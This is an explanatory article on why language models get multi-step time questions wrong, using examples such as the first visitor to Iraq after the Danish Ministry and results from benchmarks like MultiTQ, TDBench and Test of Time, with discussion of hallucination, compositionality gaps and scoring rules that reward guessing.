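# Why language models get multi-step time questions wrong, and what reduces the errors

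## What a multi-step time question asks of a model

A multi-step time question depends on the date of an event that it mentions but does not date. To answer "After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq?", for example, one has to find out when the Danish Ministry visited Iraq and then look for the next visitor. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often get questions like this wrong. Sometimes they produce a false visit or date, and sometimes they have the right facts but ignore the word "after". Researchers have mostly tried two remedies, decomposition and grounding. Decomposition splits the question into smaller questions or operations, which the model solves in order. Grounding makes the model answer from facts that a program fetches from an outside source, rather than from what the model retained from training.

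### The Iraq question by hand

*TimeR4* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *TCC-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both use the Iraq question to introduce their systems. Together, the papers include enough entries from a database of political events for a reader to work out the answer by hand.

| Visitor to Iraq | Date in the database |
|---|---|
| Evan Bayh | 4 January 2006 |
| Danish Ministry | 5 January 2006 |
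| Jack Straw | 6 January 2006 |
| Barack Obama | 7, 8 and 9 January 2006 |

The 2024 paper dates all its entries to 2016, which must be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues date the same visit by Straw, then the British foreign secretary, to 2006, and the broadcaster RFE/RL (2006) reported his arrival in Iraq on 6 January 2006. The three Obama dates presumably come from one trip that the database recorded more than once.

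The solution takes four steps.

1. Find the anchor event, meaning the event whose date the question relies on but does not state. Here it is the Danish Ministry's visit to Iraq.
2. Take its date, 5 January 2006.
3. Keep only the visits after that date. Bayh's drops out, while Straw's and Obama's stay.
4. Pick the earliest of those that remain. Straw arrived on 6 January, so the answer is Jack Straw.

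Steps 1 and 2 need one fact, the Danish visit with its date. Steps 3 and 4 need the other visits, and the model cannot start them until it has that date. Researchers use the word "hop" for a stage that needs its own fact and produces a result the next stage uses. The Iraq question has two hops.

Step 1 takes more work than it seems to. The question doesn't say what the Danish Ministry did, so the reader has to take "visit Iraq" from the second half of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues use a fuller name, the Danish Ministry of Defence and Security, but a model given only the short form has to work out which ministry is meant. And "first" can only mean the first visit recorded in the database, so a delegation missing from it does not count, no matter when it arrived.

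### The same steps as a formula

A database of this kind is a temporal knowledge graph: each fact in it consists of a subject, a relation, an object and a date or period. Straw's visit is (Jack Straw, visit, Iraq, 2006-01-06). Write $F$ for the set of all facts $(s, r, o, t)$ and $a$ for the subject of the anchor event. With $r$ fixed as "visit" and $o$ as "Iraq", the four steps become

$$t_a = \text{the date } t \text{ for which } (a, r, o, t) \in F$$

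$$C = \{(s, r, o, t) \in F : t > t_a\}$$

$$\text{answer} = \text{the subject } s \text{ of the fact in } C \text{ with the smallest } t$$

The word "after" determines the second line, and "first" determines the third. An ordering word, such as "before" or "after", restricts which events count. Changing "after" to "before" turns $>$ into $<$, and Zhang and colleagues add a third case, "same", which gives $=$. A selection word, such as "first" or "last", picks one event from those that remain, so changing "first" to "last" turns the smallest $t$ into the largest.

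Without a selection word, the answer is the whole set $C$. Sample rows from one test set on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, show the difference. A question about whom the South Korean police wanted to meet before international governmental organisations has five correct answers. Another, about the last country to receive Federica Mogherini before Ramtane Lamamra did, has only one, Iran.

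A model has to find the visits to Iraq that came after the Danish one before it picks the earliest of them. If it picks the earliest visit to Iraq first and then checks whether it came after the Danish one, it finds no answer. In the table above, the earliest visit is Bayh's on 4 January, which fails the check. The swapped order fails for every question of this form, because the Danish visit is itself a visit to Iraq, so the earliest visit in the database can never be later than it.

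The order makes no difference when a question pairs "before" with "first". If anyone visited Iraq before the Danish Ministry, the earliest of those visitors is also the earliest visitor of all, so nobody needs the Danish date to name them. The same is true of "after" with "last". Those rows come from the test set MultiTQ, which pairs "after" only with "first" and "before" only with "last". This is probably because MultiTQ leaves out questions that one can answer without using their time conditions, according to *CoSTA* (2026), a paper on question-answering systems.

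### When the dates do not settle the answer

The formula assumes that the anchor event has one date and that one fact in $C$ has the smallest $t$. Neither is guaranteed.

The anchor in a question can have more than one date. *Temp-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that plans and searches for itself, includes a case in which the search returns two visits to China by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, one on 21 February 2005 and one on 22 September 2015. The database stores the office, not the person, and two different politicians held it on those dates. "After the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who was the first to visit China?" therefore has two sensible answers some ten years apart. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Jack Straw. The Mail & Guardian's *Britain’s Straw visits Iraq amid abuse furore* (2006) reports that he landed in Baghdad again on 20 February, after his January visit.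 For the question "After Jack Straw, who was the first to visit Iraq?", the January date leads to Obama and the February date to somebody else. One can adopt a convention, such as always taking the earliest date, but the question's wording does not supply one.

Ties are the other problem, because MultiTQ dates its facts by day and not by hour, so two events on the same day have no order. Zhang and colleagues describe a question whose official answer is "Citizen (North Korea)", although events involving South Korea and a United States envoy fall on the same day. Their system returned all of them, which is the defensible response. A scorer that expects one name may still mark such an answer wrong, and *Let the Agent Search* (2026) reports this fault in its error count for a different test set. Events can also tie with the anchor. A visitor who reached Iraq on 5 January, a few hours after the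 Danish Ministry, fails the test $t > t_a$ and is left off the list.

### Four kinds of failure

Researchers call most wrong answers to these questions hallucinations, meaning outputs that state something false or unsupported, either in the answer or in a step leading to it. In *Plan of Knowledge*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the word this broadly, for reasoning chains that are "logically inconsistent or factually incorrect". The broad sense is useful as a general label, but it covers four kinds of error that need different fixes.

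A model can get a fact wrong. It might name a visitor who never went to Iraq, or state that nobody arrived between 5 and 7 January and therefore give Obama as the answer.

A model can identify the right event but give it the wrong date, and that error can make the final answer wrong even when every later step is correct. *RTQA* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which job Churchill held when Stalin's leadership ended. The model correctly identified the Soviet Union as Stalin's country, but gave 1929 instead of 1953 as the end of his rule. The later steps followed correctly from that date, so the model answered Chancellor of the Exchequer instead of Prime Minister.

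A model can also break a condition in the question even when all its facts and dates are correct. In a 2024 example from Qian and colleagues, a model answers the Iraq question with "Evan" because Evan Bayh went on 4 January. He did go then, but 4 January is not after 5 January. The model applied the selection word but ignored the ordering word. Gong and colleagues give an example with "before": "Before Kuwait, which country received the Government Delegation of North Korea's visit last?" The visit to Kuwait was on 4 June 2014, and the right answer is South Korea. A model that had the facts but could not handle "before Kuwait" answered Laos. When the question gave the date instead of "Kuwait", the model still failed to combine "before" with "last" and answered Vietnam.

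Finally, a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Suppose it dates the Danish visit to 4 January, a day early. It keeps the visits after that date, drops the Danish one because the question names it, picks the earliest of the rest and answers Jack Straw. That answer is correct only by luck, because if the date had been two days off, the model would have answered Bayh. Published examples do not always show sound steps either. For the Kuwait question, Gong and colleagues print two sample results from the middle step, China on 4 February 2008 and South Korea on 14 June 2006, and then select South Korea as the latest, although China is the later of the two. Their answer is right only if the full list contains a later visit to South Korea that the printed sample leaves out.

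### Written reasoning and retrieval

In step-by-step written reasoning, also called chain-of-thought, a model writes out its intermediate steps before it gives an answer. When asked in which year the Chancellor of the Exchequer first visited China, the model in *Temp-R1* wrote a plan with two sub-questions (when did the visits take place, and which was earliest), ran a search, and noted that the earlier of the two visits was in February 2005. A reader can check each step against the database, which is the only way to catch a right answer reached through wrong steps. The written steps can be false, and a wrong date reads as fluently as a correct one.

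Retrieval is the search that fetches facts for the model. In the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of texts or database entries for the closest matches to the question and gives them to the model, which then writes its answer. According to the survey *It's High Time* (2025), the main bottleneck for time questions is more often the quality of this search than the model that reads the results.

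The Iraq question illustrates why. Zhang and colleagues describe a search by similarity of meaning that returned Obama's visits of 7 and 8 January but missed Straw's on the 6th. A model given those results could apply "after" and "first" correctly and still answer Obama. They attribute the miss to the small overlap in meaning between Straw's entry and the question, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since "Jack Straw made a visit to Iraq" overlaps with the question about as much as "Barack Obama made a visit to Iraq" does. The important difference between the entries is the date, which has little effect on a search by meaning. Their own system sorts its lists by date before searching them.

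Some systems run one fixed search. Others let the language model decide, step by step, when to search and what to search for. Researchers call such a model an agent, and *Temp-R1* uses one.

### MultiTQ and Hits@1

Much of the research on these questions relies on MultiTQ, which Ziyang Chen, Jinzhi Liao and Xiang Zhao published in 2023. It contains about 500,000 questions, which a program generated from a temporal knowledge graph of political events between 2005 and 2015. Its six question types are divided into "Single" questions, which have one time condition, and "Multiple" questions, which combine two. The counts in the table cover the 54,584 test questions. Two of the examples are rows on Hugging Face and its sister pages, and the Equal Multi example is made up for illustration.

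| Class | Type | Test questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Equal | 17,311 | Who praised international governmental organisations on 19 January 2009? |
| Single | Before/After | 11,073 | Before May, 2014, who was blamed by Rajya Sabha? |
| Single | First/Last | 10,480 | When did the Chancellor of the Exchequer first visit China? |
| Multiple | Equal Multi | 3,207 | In 2006, who was the last to visit Iraq? |
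| Multiple | After First | 6,266 | After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq? |
| Multiple | Before Last | 6,247 | Before Kuwait, which country received the Government Delegation of North Korea's visit last? |

The standard score is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's top answer matches a reference answer. (Hits@10 gives credit if a match appears anywhere in the top ten.) Researchers also use Hits@1 in ablations, in which they remove one part of a system and measure how far the score falls. Because Hits@1 depends only on the answer, it counts "Jack Straw" as correct even if the system reached it by luck, and it doesn't show whether an error came from inventing a visit or ignoring the word "after".

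Single questions make up 71% of the test, so a system could miss every Multiple question and still score 71% overall. The class names refer to the number of time conditions, not the number of hops. The question about the South Korean police is Single because "before" is its only condition, but it takes two hops to answer. A system has to find the date of the event involving international governmental organisations before it can look for anything earlier. A gap between a system's Single and Multiple scores therefore reflects both the difficulty of an extra hop and the difficulty of an extra condition.

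## Tests from memory: which step fails

A model that answers without searching can use only what it retained from training. For the Iraq question, it would have to recall the Danish visit and its date, recall who else went to Iraq and when, and then apply "after" and "first". If it fails, either its memory has a gap or it misused what it remembers. Researchers have tried to distinguish these causes by varying the source of the questions and by grading each hop separately.

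### Scores without search

On MultiTQ, models without search get about 90% of questions wrong. In *Plan of Knowledge*, Qian and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the questions, and it answered 10.2% correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Chat answered 10.4% correctly overall and 3.4% on Multiple questions. Judging by its low scores, DeepSeek-Chat almost certainly had no facts to read either.

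ChatGPT scored much higher, 45.9%, on TimeQuestions, a smaller test set whose questions also depend on dates and order. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the facts. TimeQuestions draws on Wikidata, the public database that serves Wikipedia, and models are trained on a great deal of that material. MultiTQ draws on ICEWS, a database that software compiles from news reports of political events. Thousands of documents mention when a head of state took office, but only a few news items may have mentioned a ministry's trip to Baghdad.

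Both test sets require a model to handle words such as "before" and "first". If ChatGPT could not do that at all, it would have failed on both. The gap therefore suggests that missing knowledge is the main cause of the low MultiTQ score.

Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. ChatGPT got only 14.7% of MultiTQ's Single questions right, though many of them have no anchor event or ordering word. "Who praised international governmental organisations on 19 January 2009?" needs one fact, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to recall that fact. When the answer was a date, ChatGPT scored 2.0%. On TimeQuestions, it scored 51.1% when the question left the date implicit, as questions with an anchor event do, and 43.3% when the question stated the date, so finding the anchor's date cannot have been its main difficulty there.

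The comparison has weaknesses. TimeQuestions works in whole years, while MultiTQ often requires the exact day, so knowing roughly when something happened helps more on TimeQuestions. ChatGPT's overall MultiTQ score is given as 10.2%, but its scores for Multiple questions (7.7%) and Single questions (14.7%) average 12.7% when weighted by the number of questions. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 18.5% on MultiTQ, although it is very unlikely to have known more about diplomacy than ChatGPT.

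Some of these points probably come from guessing. Qian and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on a sample of MultiTQ's questions and tested it again, still without giving it any facts to read. Its overall score rose to 33.9%, with 45.0% on questions whose answer is a name and 7.8% on those whose answer is a date. The training seems to have taught it which countries and officials tend to be the answer, and that helps much less when the answer is one day out of eleven years.

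Guessing can make harder questions look easier. On another test set that draws on ICEWS and sorts its questions by number of hops, GPT-4o without search got 5.1% of the simple questions right and 35.3% of the complex ones. A model that cannot recall one fact is unlikely to recall several, so the complex questions must be easier to guess, perhaps because many have only a few possible answers.

Models score much higher when they can look facts up. In *Let the Agent Search*, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a search tool correctly answered more than 84% of 3,000 randomly sampled MultiTQ questions, with no extra training or worked examples. That supports the missing-knowledge explanation, but the tool could also filter facts by date and sort them, so the result does not show how well the model would have ordered the events by itself.

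### Right answers with wrong dates

To find out which hop fails, a test needs the correct result of each hop as well as the final answer. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) get both from database tables for their test, TDBench.

One table lists the Olympic Games with their host countries and dates. Another lists national leaders with the dates on which their terms began and ended. A program joins the two wherever the country matches and the periods overlap. For example, it joins these rows:

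| Table | Entry | Country | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympics | 7th Winter Games | Italy | February 1956 |
| Leaders | Giovanni Gronchi, president | Italy | 11 May 1955 to 11 May 1962 |

The program turns the joined row into a question about who was president of the country that hosted the 7th Winter Games. The question doesn't mention Italy or 1956, so a model has to find the host country and the date (first hop) and then the president at that time (second hop). In the three-hop version, the question gives the number of the Games, and the model must also work out which Games that number refers to.

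The program also needs to know that each question has one answer. It relies on a rule about the table of leaders:

$$\text{country},\ \text{role} \xrightarrow{\;T\;} \text{name}$$

The $T$ means that the rule holds at any one time, so a country can have many presidents over the years but only one at a given moment. Since each Games has one host country, the Games and the role together determine the name. GPT-4o then turns the database query into ordinary English. When Kim and colleagues checked 130 of its questions by hand, 91.5% matched the query.

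TDBench marks the dates as well as the answer. The prompts tell the model to state the dates it relied on, and "time accuracy" is the share of the required dates that it gets right:

$$T(q) = \frac{\text{required dates that the response states correctly}}{\text{required dates}}$$

If a question depends on the start and end of a term and the model gets only one of them right, it scores 50%. A stricter measure counts a response as correct only if the answer and all the required dates are right. Because models write dates in many formats, a second language model marks the responses. It agreed with human markers on 91.1% of 130 responses.

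GPT-4 answered 88.4% of the two-hop questions correctly, but got both the answer and the dates right on only 67.2%. About a quarter of its correct answers therefore came with a wrong or missing date, which grading the names alone would not catch.

Some of those answers may still rest on sound reasoning. A person can know that Gronchi was president of Italy in 1956 without knowing that his term began on 11 May 1955. A wrong start date is an error in the model's explanation, but the model may not have needed that date to reach the answer.

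Checking dates as well as answers is most useful where answers are easy to guess. TDBench also has one-step questions about current facts, such as whether joint adoption by same-sex couples is legal in Argentina. The legal questions have only two possible answers, so a model can score well on them even if it gets the date of the law wrong. Eight models averaged 83.5% on these questions when only the answer had to be right and 40.7% when the date did too. The smallest, Granite 3.1 8B, scored 90.1% and 28.6%.

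TDBench gives more evidence that gaps in memory follow gaps in the training data. Kim and colleagues sorted one-step questions by period, from 1985 to 2025, and tested the models without giving them any facts. Scores rose towards 2010 and fell sharply for 2020 to 2025. All the models showed much the same pattern, which suggests the pattern comes from what people had written about each period by the time the models were trained.

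### The error rate at each hop

Kim and colleagues also publish an error rate for each hop, defined as the probability that a model gets that hop wrong after getting the previous one right. For two-hop questions, this should be how often the model names the wrong leader after correctly identifying the host country and date.

The figure for Llama 3.1 70B cannot fit that definition. The model answered 91.9% of the two-hop questions correctly, yet its published error rate for the second hop is 68.8%. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which it got the first hop right. Each time it then got the second hop wrong, its final answer was wrong too, and only 8.1% of its answers were wrong. So

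$$0.688 \times q \le 0.081, \qquad q \le 0.118$$

Llama would have to have found the host country and date for at most 12% of the questions and named the right leader for nearly all the others without knowing the country, which is not credible.

The numbers make sense if the rate is a share of the wrong answers. TDBench has 396 multi-hop questions. If half of them have two hops, Llama got 16 of 198 wrong, and 11 of 16 is 68.8%. GPT-3.5 got 66 wrong, and 6 of 66 is 9.1%, its published rate. For some other models, the rates match only if a few wrong answers are left out of the count, so this reading is likely but not certain.

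The last two columns below follow from the published figures on that reading.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and dates | Published second-hop rate | Wrong answers out of 198 | Of these, second-hop errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 63.1% | 9.1% | 66 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 67.2% | 4.5% | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9% | 83.8% | 68.8% | 16 | 11 |
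| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.8% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 38 | about 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.8% | 77.8% | 35.1% | 40 | about 14 |
| Qwen2 72B | 78.3% | 65.2% | 50.0% | 43 | about 21 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 50.5% | 80.4% | 52 | about 42 |

Llama's rate is then 11 questions out of 198. In the table, different models also seem to fail at different hops. Nearly all of GPT-4's and GPT-4o's errors were at the first hop, on the host country or the date, and once they had those right they almost never named the wrong leader. Granite usually found the host country but failed to name its leader correctly.

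A third hop sharply lowered some models' scores but not others'. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 57.1% and Granite from 73.7% to 11.1%, while GPT-4o rose slightly, from 86.9% to 90.4%. The extra hop requires recalling one more fact, such as that the 24th Summer Olympics were the Seoul Games of 1988, and doesn't involve comparing dates.

These questions are also easier than the Iraq question in two respects. Their anchor events are among the best-documented in the world, and the models only have to recall who held an office at a given time, without listing several events after a date and picking the earliest.

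Kim and colleagues then showed the models worked examples and asked them to write out their steps. GPT-4's score rose from 67.2% to 92.4% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 83.8% to 92.9%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 63.1% to 39.4%. The models were given no new facts, so GPT-4 must already have held many of the facts it had failed to use or state. Part of the gain may come from the examples, which also show what a good answer looks like.

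One of the worked examples contains an error. It is from a variant of the prompt in which the model must list an office's holders in order. For the 1988 Seoul Games, the example gives Roh Tae-woo's term as president of South Korea as 1989 to 1993, then names him as president in 1988. The answer is right but contradicts the dates given, which is the kind of error that time accuracy is meant to catch.

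### Yes-or-no questions about periods

TDBench questions mostly test whether a model can recall facts in sequence. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on comparing dates. Its program combines facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata using temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this will happen within 40 years" or "this stays true until that begins".

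For example, one question asks whether the Victorian era (1837 to 1901) comes within 40 years of 1800. The statement is true in any year $t$ for which the period from $t$ to $t + 40$ overlaps with the era, which means any year from 1797 to 1901. That range includes 1800, so the answer is yes. The program works out such answers exactly, even for nested statements.

Li and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 recalled the right dates but compared them incorrectly. The question was whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between the first and the third year after 2000. Claude correctly stated that the series ran from December 2005 to April 2008, then answered that this "clearly falls within the specified period from 2001 to 2003". The model that answered "Evan" to the Iraq question made the same mistake.

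Nine models hallucinated in 16.7% to 39.2% of their responses to 1,800 questions of this kind, depending on the model, and in 24.7% to 59.8% of their responses to 7,200 questions that did not involve time. These figures do not support the paper's claim that models are especially prone to hallucinate about time.

The rates are hard to compare with those from other tests. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time. Li and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a correct response, so a cautious model scores higher than it would under Hits@1. But they also check the model's reasoning, and they count a correct "yes" with false supporting statements as a hallucination.

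Li and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by cause, and found more errors of inference than of knowledge. The MultiTQ scores suggest the opposite, but the two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' questions draw on Wikipedia, which the models know fairly well, so reasoning is more likely to be the step that fails. The sorting is unreliable, however. GPT-4 did it, and was right in about 71% of the 100 cases the researchers checked by hand.

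### Asking forwards and checking backwards

Another way to separate ignorance from faulty reasoning is to test the same knowledge twice. In *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues do this with TNR, a set of about 94,000 pairs they generated from ICEWS. Each pair has a question and a claim about the same facts, and the model has to judge whether the claim is true. Suppose a company launched its second electric vehicle, Y, in 2023. The question asks how many it had launched before Y, and the claim is that it had launched two by the end of 2023.

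If a model gets both answers in a pair right, it presumably understands the facts. The "consistency rate" is the share of pairs where this happens. Qian and colleagues call the model's reasoning inconsistent if it gets only one right, and they call it a blind spot if it gets both wrong.

Every TNR prompt contains 20 facts, including the ones the model needs, so TNR does not test recall. A model that gets both halves wrong has misused facts it could read. The test can show whether a model's errors come from a stable misunderstanding or are inconsistent.

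GPT-5 answered 89.7% of the questions correctly and judged 94.9% of the claims correctly, and its consistency rate was 85.2%. Qian and colleagues take the gap between those scores as a sign of unreliable reasoning. But if GPT-5's errors on questions and its errors on claims had nothing to do with each other, the consistency rate would be

$$0.897 \times 0.949 \approx 0.851$$

That almost exactly matches the observed figure, and the same holds for weaker models. DeepSeek-V3's two scores multiply to 77.4%, and its consistency rate is 77.8%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures are 26.4% and 27.9%.

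A model that misunderstood a set of facts should fail on both halves of the same pair, but these models do so barely more often than expected by chance. Most of their errors therefore look like slips on a particular question rather than a lasting confusion about the events. Alternatively, the two tasks may need different skills, since a model can reject a false claim by spotting one wrong detail.

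One of the published cases is clearly a slip, because GPT-5 got a date calculation right once and then got the same calculation wrong. The question was who used force against an armed rebel group 327 days after 2 September 2008. When GPT-5 answered the question, it counted to 26 July 2009 and got the right answer. When it checked the matching claim, it described 327 days as "about 38 days short of a full year", arrived at 25 August 2009 and rejected a true claim.

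About a third of GPT-5's 972 wrong answers contained the correct answer, so they were not reasoning errors. They also included unrequested material, such as a list of dates in response to a request for a number.

### Facts that a model holds but does not join

GPT-4's improvement when it wrote out its steps on TDBench is an example of a wider problem. A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, gave this a measure:

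$$\text{compositionality gap} = P(\text{combined question wrong} \mid \text{both parts right})$$

"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" tested models from the GPT-3 family on the two parts of a question separately and then on the combined question. When a model answered both parts correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more facts, but this error rate did not fall.

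Most of the questions were not about time. Some, for instance, asked for the telephone code of the country where a celebrity was born. But the hardest category asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born, and GPT-3 answered about 1% of these correctly.

The cause seems to lie in how a language model processes text. It passes each word through a stack of layers, and different layers contribute different knowledge. To answer a two-hop question in one pass, the model has to answer the first hop early enough for later layers to use the result in the second.

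In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the separate steps inside several open models. One of their examples asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", so the model has to identify John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. They found that the models usually worked out the linking person in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. They attribute failures to the model identifying Lennon too late, after the layers that could have supplied his wife's name.

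They tested this by copying the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue, which gave the information a second pass through the layers. This corrected up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong. That figure is generous because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a case as corrected if any pair worked. Still, it shows that the models held the second fact and could use it if the first result was available early enough. The study used links between people, works and places, not dates.

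Models appear to do worse when the fact linking the two steps is a date. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) removed questions that a model could answer because the first and last items often appear together in text, and tested only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a question with an anchor event, because the model has to find an unstated date and use it.

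Later work found that models can join some facts in one pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models on invented facts, which ruled out shortcuts. The models failed to join two invented facts but could join an invented fact to one learned in their original training. The failure therefore depends partly on how a model learned the facts.

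Newer models are also better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-hop and 3-hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning on Natural Facts*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) had models answer immediately. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-hop questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

Writing the steps down avoids most of the problem. Once a model has written "Italy, 1956", those words are part of its input, and every layer can use them to retrieve the president's name. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so the compositionality gap matters less for them than it did for GPT-3. It still matters when a model has to answer immediately.

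None of these experiments tested ordering words such as "first" and "after". To find out who won a prize in a given year, a model needs one date and one lookup. To find the first visitor after a given day, it has to recall several visits and compare their dates. A model that has learned to join two facts may still fail at this.

### Why models guess

Models often answer with a name instead of saying that they don't know a date, like when the Danish Ministry went to Iraq. TDBench measured this with questions that have no answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. The instructions let models reply that there was no answer or that they were unsure. Without any facts to read, GPT-4 got only 19.0% of these questions right.

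When the models wrote out their steps, they declined to answer more often, but not always when they should have. With the prompt that lists the holders of an office in order, GPT-3.5's score on questions with no answer rose from 56.8% to 97.1%. But it also became reluctant to answer other questions, and on those with exactly one answer, its share of correct answers with correct dates fell from 38.7% to 12.7%.

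The same weakness appears in multi-step questions that assume something false. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 of them, each with three plausible names and the option "I do not know". One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, and no Iranian won that class, so "I do not know" is the only acceptable choice.

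One group of questions, like this one, requires the model to work out a date along the way. On these, six models chose "I do not know" 23% of the time on average, compared with 25% for picking at random among the four options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, choosing it 43.7% of the time. The models did about as badly on the questions that did not involve dates, so the problem is not specific to time.

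*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to how models are trained and scored. Its argument is mathematical and does not concern multi-step questions, but one of its main examples is a person's birthday.

A model can learn grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training data, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns. If such a fact appears only once in the data, the model has little basis for telling it from a plausible false one. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The dates of minor diplomatic visits are the same kind of fact, which fits the very low scores on MultiTQ.

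The second part explains why later training does not remove the habit. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p$ points if it guesses and zero if it declines, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

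Under Hits@1, a model that names a country at random on MultiTQ will sometimes be marked correct, but a model that admits it does not know the date never will. This may partly explain why Llama 2 7B scored higher than ChatGPT.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring. A test would state a confidence threshold $t$ and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

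$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This requires the model to judge its own confidence well. A model that can't may decline too often, as GPT-3.5 did on TDBench, where it declined the questions it should have declined but also many that it could have answered.

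## Tests with the facts supplied: errors of ordering and arithmetic

When the prompt contains every fact needed to answer a question, a model cannot fail for lack of knowledge, but it can still overlook a fact, put events in the wrong order or miscalculate a date. GPT-5 got about one in ten TNR questions wrong under these conditions. Other researchers have built tests to find out which of these errors models make, and most of the tests use invented people and events instead of real ones.

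### Why the tests use invented names

In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea FC's head coaches with their dates and asked who came before Pochettino. The model correctly answered Frank Lampard, whose second spell ran from April to June 2023. When they replaced the names with codes such as E2 and E5 but kept the dates, it answered E4, the code for Potter, who had left in April. The first answer therefore probably came in part from what the model had learned about Chelsea in training.

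That is a single case, but *UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with GPT-4 on three older tests that use real facts. On the easier questions in TimeQA, one of these tests, GPT-4 scored 44% with no text to read and 74% with the relevant Wikipedia article. When invented names replaced the real ones in both the article and the question, it scored 46%, although the altered article still contained the answer.

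GPT-4 could probably get about 46% by reading alone, with memory supplying much of the rest. Some of the drop may also come from the replacement itself, which changed only exact matches of a name, though a manual check found few inconsistencies. Uddin and colleagues conclude instead that GPT-4 answers from memory, because 46% is close to 44%. But the two scores measure different things, since the model had no text when it scored 44% and no useful memories when it scored 46%.

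### Ordering questions in *Test of Time*

Half of *Test of Time* covers the logic of time. A program generates a random network of 5 to 30 entities, gives each link one or more relations with a start and an end year, and turns the result into sentences such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985". Here E11 could be a person, R21 a job and E23 an employer. Each of the 560 questions appears with its facts in five different orders, for a total of 2,800 prompts. Fatemi and colleagues tested five models in the summer of 2024.

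| Question | Average of five models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| When did E69 start being the R90 of E22? | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| How long did the second spell of E24 as the R53 of E11 last? | 74.3% | 88.9% |
| Who was the first R35 of E91? | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Whose R82 was E94 when E83 became the R20 of E59? | 64.3% | 75.7% |
| Who was the R17 of E69 in 1932? | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| Who was the R20 of E6 immediately before E59? | 56.4% | 64.0% |
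| How many entities were the R82 of E27 between 1952 and 1957? | 54.2% | 63.7% |
| Which entities were the R17 of E69, in order? | 31.7% | 38.6% |

Questions with "immediately before" have the same form as the Iraq question. GPT-4o got more than a third of them wrong, even with all the facts in the prompt.

The models do not seem to have had trouble finding the anchor's date. They did equally well on the fourth question in the table, which has an anchor event, and the fifth, which states the year. So the extra hop adds little difficulty when the facts are in the prompt, but a model that works from memory may fail at that step.

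In the table from Fatemi and colleagues, models did worse on the 1932 question, which needs one fact, than on the question about the length of a second spell, which needs several. These results don't support the paper's explanation that the pattern depends on the number of facts needed, with models doing better when one is enough. A likelier explanation is that a model can find the right sentence by matching names when a question names both entities, but has to compare the periods of several candidates when it gives only one entity and a year.

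### How many facts, and in what order

The number of facts in the prompt had a large effect. The prompts were built from seven kinds of network and varied widely in length, and the five models' average score fell as the prompts got longer.

| Network | Average number of facts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extract from Wikidata with the names removed | 25 | 86.2% |
| Star (every link goes through one entity) | 34 | 74.7% |
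| Scale-free | 53 | 74.7% |
| Barabási–Albert | 144 | 61.9% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 316 | 51.2% |
| Stochastic block model | 368 | 52.2% |
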